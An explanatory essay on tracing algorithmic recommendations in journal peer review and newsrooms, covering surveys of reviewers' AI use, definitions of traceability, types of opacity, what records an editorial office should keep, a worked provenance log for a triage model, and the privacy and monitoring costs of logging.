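# Tracing algorithmic recommendations in editorial and review work

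## What does it mean to trace a recommendation?

Scholarly journals and conferences choose what to publish through peer review. An author submits a manuscript, and an editor sends it to reviewers, experts in the field who report on its merits and faults. The editor then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Large conferences split the editor's job among many area chairs, who each weigh the reviews of a batch of papers and recommend acceptance or rejection. News editors choose stories and decide how prominently to run them.

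Software now advises people in all of these roles. It scores manuscripts, flags suspect images, proposes reviewers, summarises papers and ranks news stories. Since the arrival of large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that generate text), it also writes whole reviews. Each of these outputs counts here as a recommendation because an algorithm produces it for a person who still makes the formal decision. A recommendation is traceable when that person can find out what produced it and on what grounds, and other people can later find out what that person saw and decided. An editor who rejects a paper because of a low score owes the author a reason, and the score is a poor reason if nobody can work out where it came from.

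### One manuscript, from submission to decision

When a manuscript on sleep and memory arrives at a psychology journal, software will probably examine it before any editor does. A text-matching program compares it with millions of published documents and marks the passages that overlap. Other programs search the figures for duplicated or altered regions and look for signs of a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated papers to people who need publications. In *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review*, Vicario (2026), who directs research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, lists image manipulation, plagiarism, paper-mill indicators and citation anomalies among the things that publishers now screen for with AI. Her example of a shared service is the Integrity Hub of STM, a trade association of publishers. At this stage the software usually produces a flag, a mark on the submission that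 points the editor to, for example, figure 3 or a paragraph of the introduction.

The next stage is triage, when the editor decides whether the paper deserves reviewers' time. Many papers end here with a desk rejection, a refusal without outside review. The volume of submissions makes help at this stage attractive. Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review* that submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, rose 42% after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A triage tool may produce a single score or a written summary. Silverchair's *Editor AI Console* works inside ScholarOne, a system journals use to handle submissions. It takes in the journal's aims and scope and summarizes a manuscript's methodology, ethical considerations and readiness for publication. Silverchair, the vendor, says more than 20 publishing partners are in the pilot and plans to release the tool in stages through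 2026.

A paper that passes triage needs reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Decision Making* (2021), a discussion document from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, describes systems that use machine learning to search large databases of researchers and match candidates with the text of the manuscript. These systems can also send the invitations. By August 2025, many publishing systems had tools for finding reviewers and for screening manuscripts for scope, quality and integrity, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025).

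The reviews themselves may come partly from software. A reviewer may paste passages into a chatbot and submit its draft under his or her own name. Or the venue may commission a review from a language model and label it, as the AAAI-26 conference did for each of the 22,977 papers it sent to full review, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). Readers can see from the label that a model wrote the review, but a chatbot draft submitted by a reviewer looks like a human opinion, so the editor has no reason to ask what produced it.

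At the end, the editor weighs the reviews and writes to the author, and software can help with this too. *High-impact AI in editorial review and decision making*, guidance published by Frontiers, gives editors ready-made prompts (written instructions to a language model) for finding mismatches between abstract and results, tagging each main claim as supported, overstated or unsupported, and drafting the decision letter from the editor's own notes.

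These recommendations build on one another. A low triage score can end the process before any expert reads the paper. The suggested reviewers determine whose objections the editor will hear, and a summary affects how the editor reads everything after it. Outputs from several suppliers may have shaped the final letter, and the editor may remember only the last one.

COPE's distinction between automation and AI matters for tracing. Automation follows explicit rules that its developers wrote, such as holding back a submission when a file is missing, so anyone who has the rule can explain why it was applied. A machine-learning system derives its patterns from past examples, so nobody wrote down the rule that put one reviewer above another. COPE also describes cases where nobody receives advice, as when overlap results from a program such as iThenticate trigger a rejection that no human checks.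 That is an AI-based decision rather than a recommendation, but the distinction is less clear in practice. An editor who confirms forty flagged rejections in fifteen minutes makes those decisions in little more than name.

Newsrooms have similar tools. Software sifts documents for possible stories, and ranking systems order the items on a homepage by what readers will probably click, though editors can often override them. *From fringe to frontline*, by the trade publication Digiday, reports that the *Financial Times* used AI to categorise 10,800 complaints from Tesla customers, which led to a story about staff cuts under Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc. are approaching AI in 2026* presents a survey in which 93% of respondents said their companies used AI in the last quarter of 2025, up from 42% in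 2022. The survey counts AI used for any purpose, so it is a poor guide to how often software advises news editors. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI, 2026) notes that newsroom guidelines rarely cover procurement, although the algorithms inside third-party tools may subtly influence editorial decisions.

### How common the advice is, and who can see it

Frontiers surveyed 1,645 active researchers in May and June 2025. Its announcement of the results, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. The word "use" overstates the finding. Frontiers' whitepaper, *Unlocking AI's untapped potential* (2025), says the survey asked how often people use AI tools when they review, and adds that regular use remains limited. *AI in peer review* (2025), a companion article for younger researchers, describes reviewers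 who "have tried" AI. The 53% probably includes everyone who chose any answer other than "never".

Most of this use is fairly superficial. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), a summary by an American standards body, lists writing the report (59%), summarising the findings (29%) and flagging misconduct (28%) as uses. The 59% must be a share of those who use AI, since it exceeds the 53% who do. Only around 19% use AI to help with methodology, statistics or the logic of an argument. Use is higher in China (77%) and Africa (65%) than in Europe (46%) and North America (31%), and higher among reviewers with up to five years' experience (61%) than among those with fifteen or more (45%).

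The survey's whitepaper reports that 24% of reviewers increased their use of AI over the past year. NISO misreads this as the share of researchers who used AI for peer review in 2024, which would mean that use more than doubled in a year. The 24% figure indicates growth, but it can't be used to calculate whether use doubled.

Other surveys give lower numbers. IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025* (2025) found that 32% of respondents had used generative AI as reviewers. It also cites 12% in a 2024 survey by the publisher Wiley and an estimate by Liang and colleagues that AI had written or augmented 7 to 17% of reviews at AI conferences. IOP publishes in the physical sciences, and its sample was small, at 348 researchers (Feetham-Walker, 2025, *How is AI used in peer review?*). The studies also measure different things, since Liang and colleagues analysed the text of reviews, while surveys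 depend on what people admit. IOP does not let reviewers write any part of a report with generative AI, which gives some of them a reason not to admit using it. A range from a third to a half fits the 2025 surveys, and the true figure in late 2026 may well be higher.

Much less evidence exists on whether researchers can see the software on the journal's side. NextShark's *Half of peer reviewers now use AI*, a news story about the Frontiers survey, reports that 75% of researchers cannot tell whether journals use AI. That figure remains unconfirmed, because it appears in neither of Frontiers' own two articles on the survey, and the story misreports another result. It presents the 87% of early-career researchers who use AI tools for any purpose as the share who use them in peer review. Weaker evidence points the same way as the 75% figure. A commenter on Vicario's post wrote that most reviewers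 do not know about the integrity checks that publishers run before review. LIBER's *When AI Guidance is Hard to Navigate* reports, apparently from the Frontiers survey, that only 16% of researchers used publishers' policy pages to ensure good practice, so whatever a publisher posts there reaches few of them.

Publishers openly acknowledge that they use such tools. Frontiers describes its assistant AIRA, which runs quality checks alongside human validation. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, write that Springer Nature has introduced AI-assisted tools at several stages, including the administration of peer review. They also report that researchers are notably comfortable with AI in reviewer matching and initial screening. An author cannot learn from such statements whether a tool assessed her manuscript, what it produced,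 or what the editor did about it.

### What traceability means

The term "traceability" comes from engineering, where it has several slightly different definitions. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), a preprint on how organisations release AI systems, collects three. The software life-cycle standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish a relationship between two or more "logical entities", especially where one precedes another, as a requirement precedes the test that checks it. A technical report on configuration management defines it as the degree to which each element of a product establishes its reason for existing. NIST, the American standards institute, ties traceability to accountability in security principle SA-8(22), which requires that it be possible to trace a security-relevant action to the entity on whose behalf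 it is taken.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 definition is about links, the configuration-management report's is about reasons, and NIST's is about who is responsible for an action. An editorial office could satisfy one definition and fail the others. For example, it might know that score 34 belongs to manuscript 1182 (a link) without knowing why the journal computes such a score or which editor relied on it.

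Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, asks for more than any of the three alone. He argues that people must be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does. Records of how the system was built and how it operates must also connect with the goals of governance. For editors, knowing the purpose can be decisive. Suppose a vendor trained a triage tool to predict which papers a journal's past editors would accept. The score then measures resemblance to earlier acceptances. An editor who treats it as a measure of quality will be wrong even if the score is calculated correctly and every input is visible, and only knowing what the tool was for would reveal the mistake.

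*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar definition from legal and policy work: the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, with links back to design choices, data use and responsible parties. The time matters because vendors update their models, and a score from March may be impossible to reproduce in June.

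For editorial work, these accounts combine fairly naturally. Traceability is the degree to which people can link a recommendation to its inputs, the system that produced it, the system's purpose, the grounds for the output and the person who acted on it. It is a matter of degree because each link can be missing, weak or strong.

Azarang also places traceability between two related concepts, provenance and justifiability. *Provenance* concerns where a thing came from, for example that a score came from version 3.2 of the triage tool, which received the file on a given date. *Traceability* concerns how things relate, for example that the score belongs to a particular manuscript and that a rejection followed it. *Justifiability*, the only one of the three that a step can fail, concerns whether the evidence available at the time warranted that step.

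The case behind the preprint shows that a recommendation can pass at one level of tracing and fail at another. A software pipeline with a blocking test authorised a release, yet the field that should have identified the tested item was empty in all fourteen evidence records, so nobody could tell what the evidence referred to. The editorial counterpart would be a triage score for the first version of a manuscript that stays attached to the revised version. The score's provenance may be impeccable, but a justifiability check would block a desk rejection based on it, because the score describes a different text.

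The scheme applies only partly to editing. Azarang is a single author writing about software releases, and he uses "justifiability" in his own narrow sense, as a formal check of records. He says the check does not cover whether an approval reflects real consideration or mere ritual. In an editorial office, that would leave out much of what an author means when she asks whether her rejection was justified, since the editor may have had the right score for the right file and still given it no thought.

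### Two directions

People trace recommendations in two directions. An editor looking at a score needs to trace the recommendation back to its grounds within minutes, before deciding. An author who appeals, or an auditor who examines a journal's conduct, starts from the decision and needs to trace it back to the people and systems behind it, perhaps months later. A journal that can do one may not be able to do the other, as an invented example of a triage score shows.

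Suppose the psychology journal's tool scores every submission from 0 to 100 and suggests desk rejection below 40. The score is a weighted sum: half the weight goes to fit with the journal's scope, three tenths to completeness of reporting and two tenths to language. The sleep manuscript gets 20 for scope, 50 for reporting and 45 for language, so its total is

0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 45 = 10 + 15 + 9 = 34.

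The screen shows the editor all three components and the words that most affected the scope figure. She notices that the paper uses "consolidation" where papers in her journal usually use "memory", and that the tool didn't treat the two words as related. A fair scope figure would be about 80, which would raise the total to 64. She can disregard the suggestion and explain why.

But this tool might store nothing, so that each update overwrites the components and no log connects a score with an editor's action. If a hurried colleague rejected the paper and the author appealed five months later, the journal could not establish what score was on the screen, which version of the tool computed it or whether the colleague looked at the score. The journal could not trace the decision, even though an editor could have traced the recommendation to its grounds on the day.

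Suppose the journal instead uses a neural network (a model whose output depends on a very large number of learned numerical weights) that displays only "34". This time the office records the exact file, the model version, the hour, the editor's account, and a rejection fifty seconds after the score appeared. An auditor can reconstruct the episode almost completely, but nobody, including the editor, can say what about the paper led to the score.

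The two failures differ in how permanent they are. If the journal kept the file and the vendor kept the model, an analyst can later run the model on altered copies of the manuscript and learn something about what changes the score, but a record that was never made cannot be recovered. But a later analysis doesn't help an editor who has already had to decide, so keeping good records doesn't make it acceptable to show editors a score without an explanation.

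The directions also join, because an author who appeals usually wants the grounds as well as the names, and she can reach them only through the record of what the editor saw. Since one recommendation feeds the next, she may have to trace them through several systems. Singh, Cobbe and Norval call this *decision provenance*, which *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises as tracing the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its flow-on effects across interconnected components. On this view, inspecting one model is too narrow because the data crosses technical and organisational boundaries. For the sleep manuscript, these would include the boundaries between the text-matching service, the submission system, the triage tool's vendor and the journal's own office.

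### Transparency, explanation and disclosure

Journals and vendors often promise something that sounds like traceability and covers only part of it.

*Transparency* is openness about a system. Researchers who evaluate recommender systems use the word for whether users understand why they received an item, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* observes that this concerns what users perceive rather than where the underlying information comes from. A user may therefore feel well informed about a recommendation that nobody could trace. In Silverchair's product, transparency means that editors can view, change and refine the prompts behind the AI summaries. This is useful because an editor can check whether the tool looked for the right things, but the prompt does not reveal why the model called a manuscript's methodology sound. And because editors may rewrite the prompts, an old summary is traceable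 only if somebody kept the prompt that produced it. Kroll treats transparency as a means to accountability, and traceability as what shows when, how and why transparency serves that end.

An *explanation* is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced a particular output. The editor usually relies on one to find the grounds for a recommendation, and it is useful only to the degree that it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. A plausible sentence beside the score can be wrong about the score. Even a faithful explanation leaves out matters that traceability includes, such as who chose the threshold of 40 and who pressed the button. An explanation of the model also will not reveal problems that originate outside it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that problems with a decision often originate there, in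 the purpose people use the model for or in the assumptions they made when they designed and adopted it.

*Disclosure* is a statement that somebody used AI. It is the least demanding of these ideas, yet people often skip it. A third of the respondents in Springer Nature's survey had never disclosed their use of AI when submitting or publishing. A disclosure can also be complete but uninformative. Frontiers asks editors and reviewers to keep a brief internal note of how they used AI, and its guidance includes "structure only" and "language clarity" as sample wording. An editor can learn from such a note that a reviewer had help, but not which objections in the review began as AI suggestions or whether the reviewer checked them against the manuscript.

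### Who owes an account, and what gets in the way

Traceability is valuable mainly because someone may be entitled to ask for an account. Cobbe and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's model, in which accountability is a relationship between an *actor*, who gives an account, and a *forum*, which receives it. The account must be good enough for the forum to discuss and judge, and the forum must be able to impose consequences. Information does not amount to accountability if nobody can use it to question the actor, or if it changes nothing whatever it reveals.

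In publishing, the actor may be the editor, the publisher or the vendor of a tool, and each can answer for different things. An editor can explain why she followed a score but usually can't explain how the vendor trained the model. Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of accountability by forum: political (elected representatives), legal (courts), administrative (auditors and regulators), professional (peers) and social (civil society and individuals). An editor's dealings with fellow editors and reviewers fall under professional accountability, and an author's demand for reasons is closest to social accountability. A newspaper that uses software to rank stories on its homepage is also socially accountable to its readers, who rarely learn that software helped rank them.

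Each forum needs a different account, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that deciding what to record requires asking who will want to know. Their broader proposal, reviewability, is to record a whole decision process so that others can examine it afterwards. Opacity makes this difficult, and they describe six types. The editorial examples in the table are invented.

| Type of opacity | Cause | Example in an editorial office |
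|---|---|---|
| Intentional | An organisation conceals details for commercial reasons | A vendor refuses to reveal what data its triage tool learned from |
| Illiterate | The person lacks the technical knowledge to understand the process | An editor receives a list of model coefficients and cannot read it |
| Intrinsic | Machine computation and human reasoning do not match | The vendor's own engineers cannot put the grounds of a 34 into words |
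| Unwitting | Nobody realises that part of the process matters for accountability | The office logs every score but not who set the threshold |
| Strategic | Somebody deliberately presents information in an inaccessible way | A publisher answers an appeal with 300 pages of raw logs |
| Inadvertent | Somebody presents information inaccessibly without meaning to | The screen shows forty indicators when the editor needs two |

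The intentional, illiterate and intrinsic types come from Burrell's work, and Danaher gave them these names. Stohl and colleagues described the strategic and inadvertent types as a paradox of transparency, in which more visibility leaves people knowing less. Cobbe and colleagues added unwitting opacity, which may be the most common type in editorial offices because it requires neither secrecy nor a complicated model. The hurried colleague's vanished score is an example. Before any of the six types matters, an author has to know that software assessed her paper, since otherwise she has no reason to ask what the assessment was based on.

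Cobbe and colleagues expect record-keeping to substantially address intentional and unwitting opacity. This is persuasive for unwitting opacity, because a duty to record forces an office to notice what it had overlooked. But it seems too hopeful about intentional opacity, since a vendor can keep complete logs and still refuse to show them. The forum then needs a contract, a policy or a law that compels access. Intrinsic opacity most affects the editor, who wants grounds before she decides, and more logging will not supply them.

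Because of the strategic and inadvertent types, showing everything to everyone would not work. Three components and a few words were enough for the editor of the sleep manuscript. Her author would need a paragraph that names the tool and its part in the decision, and an auditor would want the file, the version and the times. If the journal sent any one of these accounts to all three people, at least two of them would learn nothing useful.

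## What must be recorded?

The accounts that editors, authors and auditors need all come from records, and a journal has to choose what to keep before it knows who will ask. Cobbe and colleagues developed reviewability partly to guide that choice. They took the idea from English administrative law, under which courts reviewing a public body's decision generally examine how the official reached it rather than whether it was right. They check whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, appeared biased, and made the decision herself. She may take advice, but she can't hand the whole decision to someone else.

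Examining a decision as a process suits editorial work rather well. It is hard to prove that a rejected paper deserved acceptance, but an investigator can establish that the editor relied on a score for the wrong version of it. The process starts before anybody buys the software and continues after the decision letter goes out. Cobbe and colleagues borrow this approach from the legal review of public bodies, but they don't propose to hold private organisations to the same legal standards.

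### The records of each stage

The process has four stages in their scheme: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation.

Commissioning covers everything that brings a tool into use, and it is mainly managers who must account for it. For a triage tool, the publisher would keep the minutes that explain why it wanted one, a statement of the tool's purpose, and a description of the procedure the tool replaced. It would also keep any assessment of the tool's likely effects, such as whether the language score would penalise authors who write English as a second language, and a note of what changed as a result. The contract also belongs in the record. Cobbe and colleagues want purchasers to be able to audit their suppliers or compel them to provide information. They mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system calculated rental subsidies, because it came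 from a third party and counted as protected intellectual property. A journal that signs a contract without an audit clause may not notice until an appeal, when it has little power to renegotiate.

The vendor usually builds the model. The relevant records describe which journals' past decisions went into the training data, how the developers handled gaps in it, which methods they tried and dropped, and how they tested the result. Datasheets are an existing standard form for describing a dataset, and model cards are one for describing a trained model's intended use and performance. The developers should also record their proxies, which are the measurable things they chose to stand for what they cared about. Schools use grade averages as a proxy for success, and a triage tool may use past acceptance as a proxy for quality.

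The record should also state which measure of success was chosen, because reasonable measures can conflict. Cobbe and colleagues describe an American model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who committed no further offence, the model rated black defendants medium or high risk at over double the rate for white defendants. The model's developers replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both facts were correct, and no adjustment could have made the model fair in both senses. A publisher that buys a paper-mill detector faces a similar choice. It can want honest authors in every country to face the same chance of a false flag, or it can want a flag to mean the same probability of fraud in every country. If the true rate of fraud differs between countries, an imperfect detector can't generally do both. An author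 who complains of bias should be able to learn which of the two the vendor aimed for.

In the decision-making stage, the journal uses the tool. The records cover staff training, the tool's connection to the submission system, the inputs and outputs of each run, what the screen showed the editor, and what followed from the decision. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what happens in practice, because it tends to differ from written procedure. For example, a manual may require two people to confirm every rejection the software suggests, but only a log can reveal that one person confirmed most of them.

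A manuscript's record should show how somebody resolved each flag. *AI Integrity Screening Needs Clear Escalation Rules*, a trade-press editorial from Knowledgespeak, says that "A screening flag is not a finding." If software marks figure 3 as a possible duplicate, the record should show what it marked, who looked at it, what that person checked, what the author said when asked, and why the office closed the matter or passed it on. The editorial offers no data, but the advice is sensible because many people handle a manuscript. A production editor who finds an old flag with no recorded outcome has to start the inquiry again or trust that somebody finished it.

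During the investigation stage, auditors should record the reasons for the audit, its method, its findings and any repairs. When the journal answers an appeal, it should keep a copy of the answer and record who received it and the basis for it, so that a later investigator can compare the answer with the evidence.

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues distinguish records about a system, such as contracts, test results and manuals, from records the system produces, such as logs. An office needs both so that it can compare what happened, as recorded in the logs, with what should have happened, as described in the manuals.

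### What an explanation of the model leaves out

Mistakes often originate outside the model. Even with a perfectly faithful explanation of the sleep manuscript's low score, an investigator would want to know whether anybody had tested the tool on sleep research, whether the score belonged to the current file, and whether the editor read anything besides the score.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that someone reviewing a decision can often test it without understanding the model. To find out whether an official relied on irrelevant information, the reviewer can look at the factors the designer selected, the training data, the data entered in this case, and the outputs the official used. If an author suspects that her university counted against her, the reviewer may be able to settle the question within minutes by checking the list of inputs.

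A record of the inputs may not show whether the author's university influenced a recommendation, because machine-learning systems can use proxies. The university may be missing from the inputs while a grant number or an ethics committee's name reveals it. The investigator then has to test the model, for instance by changing those details and running it again. The argument for records is therefore strongest for errors in how people chose and used a tool, and weaker for unfairness that the model learned from its data. Cobbe and colleagues count explanations among the records worth keeping, but object that so much research stops there.

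A further difficulty is that whoever gives an explanation also chooses its contents and may leave things out, as Williams, Cloete and colleagues point out in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*. Under reviewability, the person examining the decision can look for the information she needs. The paper describes traceability as the evidence that makes the other duties possible, since a journal cannot explain or defend what it did not record.

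Partial records can lead an editorial office to blame the wrong cause. If the office logs every output of its triage tool but not the changes staff make to the tool's instructions, a sudden rise in suggested rejections will look like a fault in the model. The real cause may be that a managing editor added the words "be strict about scope" to the instructions.

### One recommendation written out in full

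When several suppliers contribute to a decision, their records are easier to combine if they share a vocabulary. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has published one called PROV. According to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing documents and data, the twelve PROV documents appeared on 30 April 2013 and suit any field, including journalism. W3C's *PROV-DM*, which sets out the model, describes a thing's history in terms of entities, activities and agents.

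An *entity* is a thing with a history, such as a manuscript file or a recommendation. An *activity* is something that happens over a period and uses or produces entities, such as a run of the model. An *agent* is responsible for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The standard also defines links between them. For example, a run *uses* version 2 of a manuscript and *generates* a recommendation, and an editor can act *on behalf of* a publisher. A set of such statements forms a *bundle*, whose own history can be recorded, so an auditor can check who wrote the log. Software such as the Python library prov can produce records in this form.

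Suppose the psychology journal has replaced its scoring tool with a language model. The model receives the manuscript, a set of instructions, and a few passages that a search program retrieves from the journal's scope statement and past issues. It recommends review or desk rejection and gives a reason. The invented example below shows a complete entry for the sleep manuscript. A digest is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and the table shows only the beginning and end of each one.

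| Field | Entry | In PROV terms |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | No. 1182, version 2, received 2 March 2026, 16:40; digest 7c1e…04 | Entity |
| Model version | Triage model 3.2, supplied by the vendor | Agent (software) |
| Instructions | "Compare the manuscript with the journal's scope. Recommend review or desk rejection. Give one reason." Managing editor's text of 12 January | Entity |
| Configuration | Digest b83a…5f, covering model version, instructions, retrieval settings and run settings | Entity |
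| Retrieved passages | Scope statement, paragraph 2; abstracts of two papers from 2023 and 2025 | Entities |
| Run | 3 March, 08:10:05 to 08:10:41 | Activity |
| Output | "Desk rejection. The paper is about consolidation during sleep. The journal publishes work on memory." | Entity |
| Editor's first view | 10:02:15: "In scope, design looks sound, send to review." | Entity, from editor E-07 |
| What the screen showed | The output in full; the retrieved passages behind a link, which the editor opened | Entity |
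| Time viewed | 10:04:30 to 10:06:50 | Activity |
| Decision | 10:09:05: send to review | Entity, from editor E-07 |
| Reasons | "Consolidation is a memory process. The tool treated it as a separate subject." | Entity, from editor E-07 |

Software can fill in most of these fields automatically. The editor has to type the first view and the reasons, so those fields take the most effort, but they are probably also the most valuable. The row about the screen is easy to forget. Without it, an auditor who found the passages in the log might wrongly assume that the editor had considered them, even if they had stayed behind an unopened link.

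PROV sets no standard for a good decision. Azarang observes that it imposes no requirements on the plans people follow, so a flawless record can describe a bad decision to reject a paper. Calling the model an agent also doesn't determine who is accountable for the outcome.

### Keeping the decision apart from the advice

The entry stores the model's output and the editor's decision as separate entities from separate agents. If the tool filled in a single "triage outcome" field and the editor changed it to "send to review", the record that the tool had advised otherwise would be lost. The journal then could not count how often its editors disagree with the software, which is one of the few ways to find out whether they exercise any judgement over it.

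Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026), in *TRACE*, arrive at a similar rule for research teams that use AI. They had language models extract working practices from hundreds of papers on software engineering and security, and grouped the results into five principles. One is to record what happened, in what order and why. Another is to separate producing a piece of work from deciding to accept it, because whoever accepts it also becomes accountable for it. Their own software shows work as unaccepted until someone accepts it. Nobody has yet tested whether teams that follow the principles do better research, and they have only planned a pilot. But an editorial office has reason to keep production and acceptance separate even if its decisions don't improve, because otherwise it can't establish who made them.

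The order of the time stamps matters most when the editor and the tool agree. Suppose both favoured rejection. If the editor wrote down her view at 10:02 and opened the recommendation at 10:04, the journal has two opinions, and hers does not depend on the tool's. If she opened the recommendation first, she may have done little more than repeat it. The log could contain the same words in both cases, so the journal needs the times to tell them apart.

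The journal must record when the editor saw the advice as well as when the model produced it. In the example, the model finished almost two hours before the editor wrote her first view, so an auditor with only the time of the run would wrongly conclude that she had seen the advice first. The system should also hide the recommendation until she saves her view, record the times automatically, and prevent later changes to the record. Even then, the recorded order is only evidence that she formed her view independently, because she may have seen the recommendation in a notification email or heard about it from a colleague.

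Azarang also points out that an approval should come after the evidence said to support it, and that a rejection stamped 08:09 can't be based on a recommendation that appeared at 08:10. The check is easy when both times are recorded, but he found no platform or framework that performs it. One system he examined overwrites its "last modified by" field at every edit, so after a few corrections the field shows the last editor instead of the person who approved the release.

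### Names and digests

The name "Triage model 3.2" refers to whatever the vendor currently attaches to it. The digest b83a…5f is computed from the contents of the configuration. If the managing editor adds "be strict about scope" to the instructions, the model may well recommend more rejections while its name stays the same. The digest will change completely, because altering even one character of the input produces a different string. An auditor who finds the same digest on two entries can be practically certain that the recorded configuration was the same for both.

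In practice, names can stop matching what they identify. Azarang describes a software operation in which every digest was correct but the release name was wrong twelve times in a row. He also cites research on the largest public registry of AI models, where about 41% of changes to models' weights appeared in neither the name nor the documentation. On the hosting platform Vercel, a team can change its routing rules so that a different model answers requests, without changing the deployment's identity.

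His survey examined how well 47 existing platforms record configurations. Of these, 20 build and release software, and 27 host models or run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock. He graded four kinds of record for each platform, then had all 188 gradings repeated without access to the first results. The four records were a digest of the finished software or model, an approval with a name and time, an account of origins, and a digest of the full configuration, which includes the model version, instructions, tool definitions, retrieval settings and run settings.

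No platform recorded a digest of the full configuration by default, though two offered a digest of part of it as an option. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms instead gave the configuration a fixed version number by default. This is better than nothing, but a version number is only a label and is not derived from the configuration's contents.

Like the rest of this single-author preprint, the survey concerns software delivery, so it is not direct evidence about editorial tools. It graded vendors' documentation, which may differ from what their systems do. Language models did the grading under written rules, and Azarang reviewed the results. Two grading passes, one of them blind, agreed on only 78 of 108 main gradings for the model and agent platforms. On the central question, however, they agreed for 43 of the 47 platforms, and the blind pass found no default digest on any platform.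 One documented counterexample would overturn this finding, and Azarang expects the finding to go out of date as standards develop.

An editorial vendor that builds on one of these platforms would therefore probably have to compute the digest itself. The journal can do part of the work, since it controls the instructions and perhaps the retrieval settings. It usually can't inspect the model's weights, so it can record only the model's name unless the vendor supplies a digest. Customers may also have to do more of this work themselves, as OpenAI plans to close its services for storing versions of prompts and agents on 30 November 2026 and expects customers to keep that record in their own repositories.

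A digest can show that two configurations differ but not how, so the office must also keep the configuration itself. It must log the output too, because language models often generate text partly at random, and running the same configuration again may produce a different answer.

### What a log cannot show, and what it can expose

A log can show that somebody opened a recommendation, but not that they considered it. The editor in the example had the recommendation open for two minutes and twenty seconds, during which she may have read it carefully or done something else. Written reasons help, particularly when they mention something specific to the manuscript, but a busy editor can paste the same sentence into many entries. The log also covers only the tools connected to it, so it does not record a reviewer or journalist quietly using a private chatbot.

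People also behave differently when they know a system is recording them. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, in sectors such as commerce and finance. Of these, 22 said that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, and 23 that employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Similarly, an editor who learns that auditors look for long viewing times can leave the window open without reading what it shows.

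In the same survey, however, 58 respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the change positive. Some said that staff had become more careful. The sample came from an online recruitment service and most respondents had no more than five years' experience, so we can't use the results to predict what would happen in a journal, but they do show that both positive and negative reactions are possible.

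Monitoring is a more serious worry. In 47% of cases, respondents said that their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. A triage log could easily be used this way, because it contains the number of manuscripts each editor handled, the seconds spent on each, and how often the editor overruled the software. If a publisher treats frequent disagreement as inefficiency, the log will weaken the judgement it was supposed to document, because editors will have a reason to agree with the software.

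The content of the records can also put confidentiality at risk. A manuscript is confidential until publication, and a log that copies its text creates a second place from which it can leak. A log of reviewers' activity links names to reports that the reviewers expected to be anonymous. The stakes can be even higher in a newsroom. If a reporter uses software to sort leaked documents, a full record of the inputs duplicates what the source handed over and may help identify the source. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records may interest the police or surveillance programmes. Storing a digest instead of the document offers less protection than it seems to, because an employer who holds the original can compute the same digest and confirm that the newspaper had the file.

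Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, examine this conflict in peer review. Pasting a manuscript into a public chatbot breaks many venues' rules even if the reviewer then writes every word of the report herself. The proof would be on her own computer, where collecting it would be most invasive. They reject keystroke logging because it would replace one failure of governance with another. They prefer to give reviewers an approved tool and log what happens inside it. This records the permitted use without searching anybody's computer, though it can't detect a reviewer who uses a different tool. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS already allows its reviewers to use only a tool it has approved, and only for certain papers.

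Finally, a journal can record too much. Chappidi and colleagues mention mobile applications that generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. Records on that scale cost money to store and make it harder for an investigator to find the entry that matters. Cobbe and colleagues propose four tests for a record: it should be relevant to the people who may ask for an account, accurate and complete, proportionate in its detail, and comprehensible to whoever will read it. Completeness can require keeping more than proportionality allows, so somebody still has to decide how much to record.

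### Recording less, and showing it to fewer people

Tiered access is the most obvious remedy. Since authors and auditors need different information, the journal can open the whole entry only to auditors, withhold reviewers' names from authors, and show the vendor only what it needs to repair the tool. The journal can also store the list that links account E-07 to a person separately, and record each time someone opens it. A written rule that managers may not use the log to assess editors would partly address the worry about monitoring, if staff had a way to enforce it. But access rules offer little protection against theft or a court order, so it is safer to keep material that identifies journalists' sources out of the log altogether.

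Retention limits reduce the amount that can leak. The journal might delete the manuscript text and retrieved passages from the log once the period for appeals has passed, and keep the digests, decision and reasons for longer. Deleting the inputs would make some questions impossible to answer. For example, if someone alleged misconduct six years after publication, nobody could rerun the model on the original inputs to see what it would have recommended. The decision and its reasons take up very little space, so it makes sense to keep them longest.

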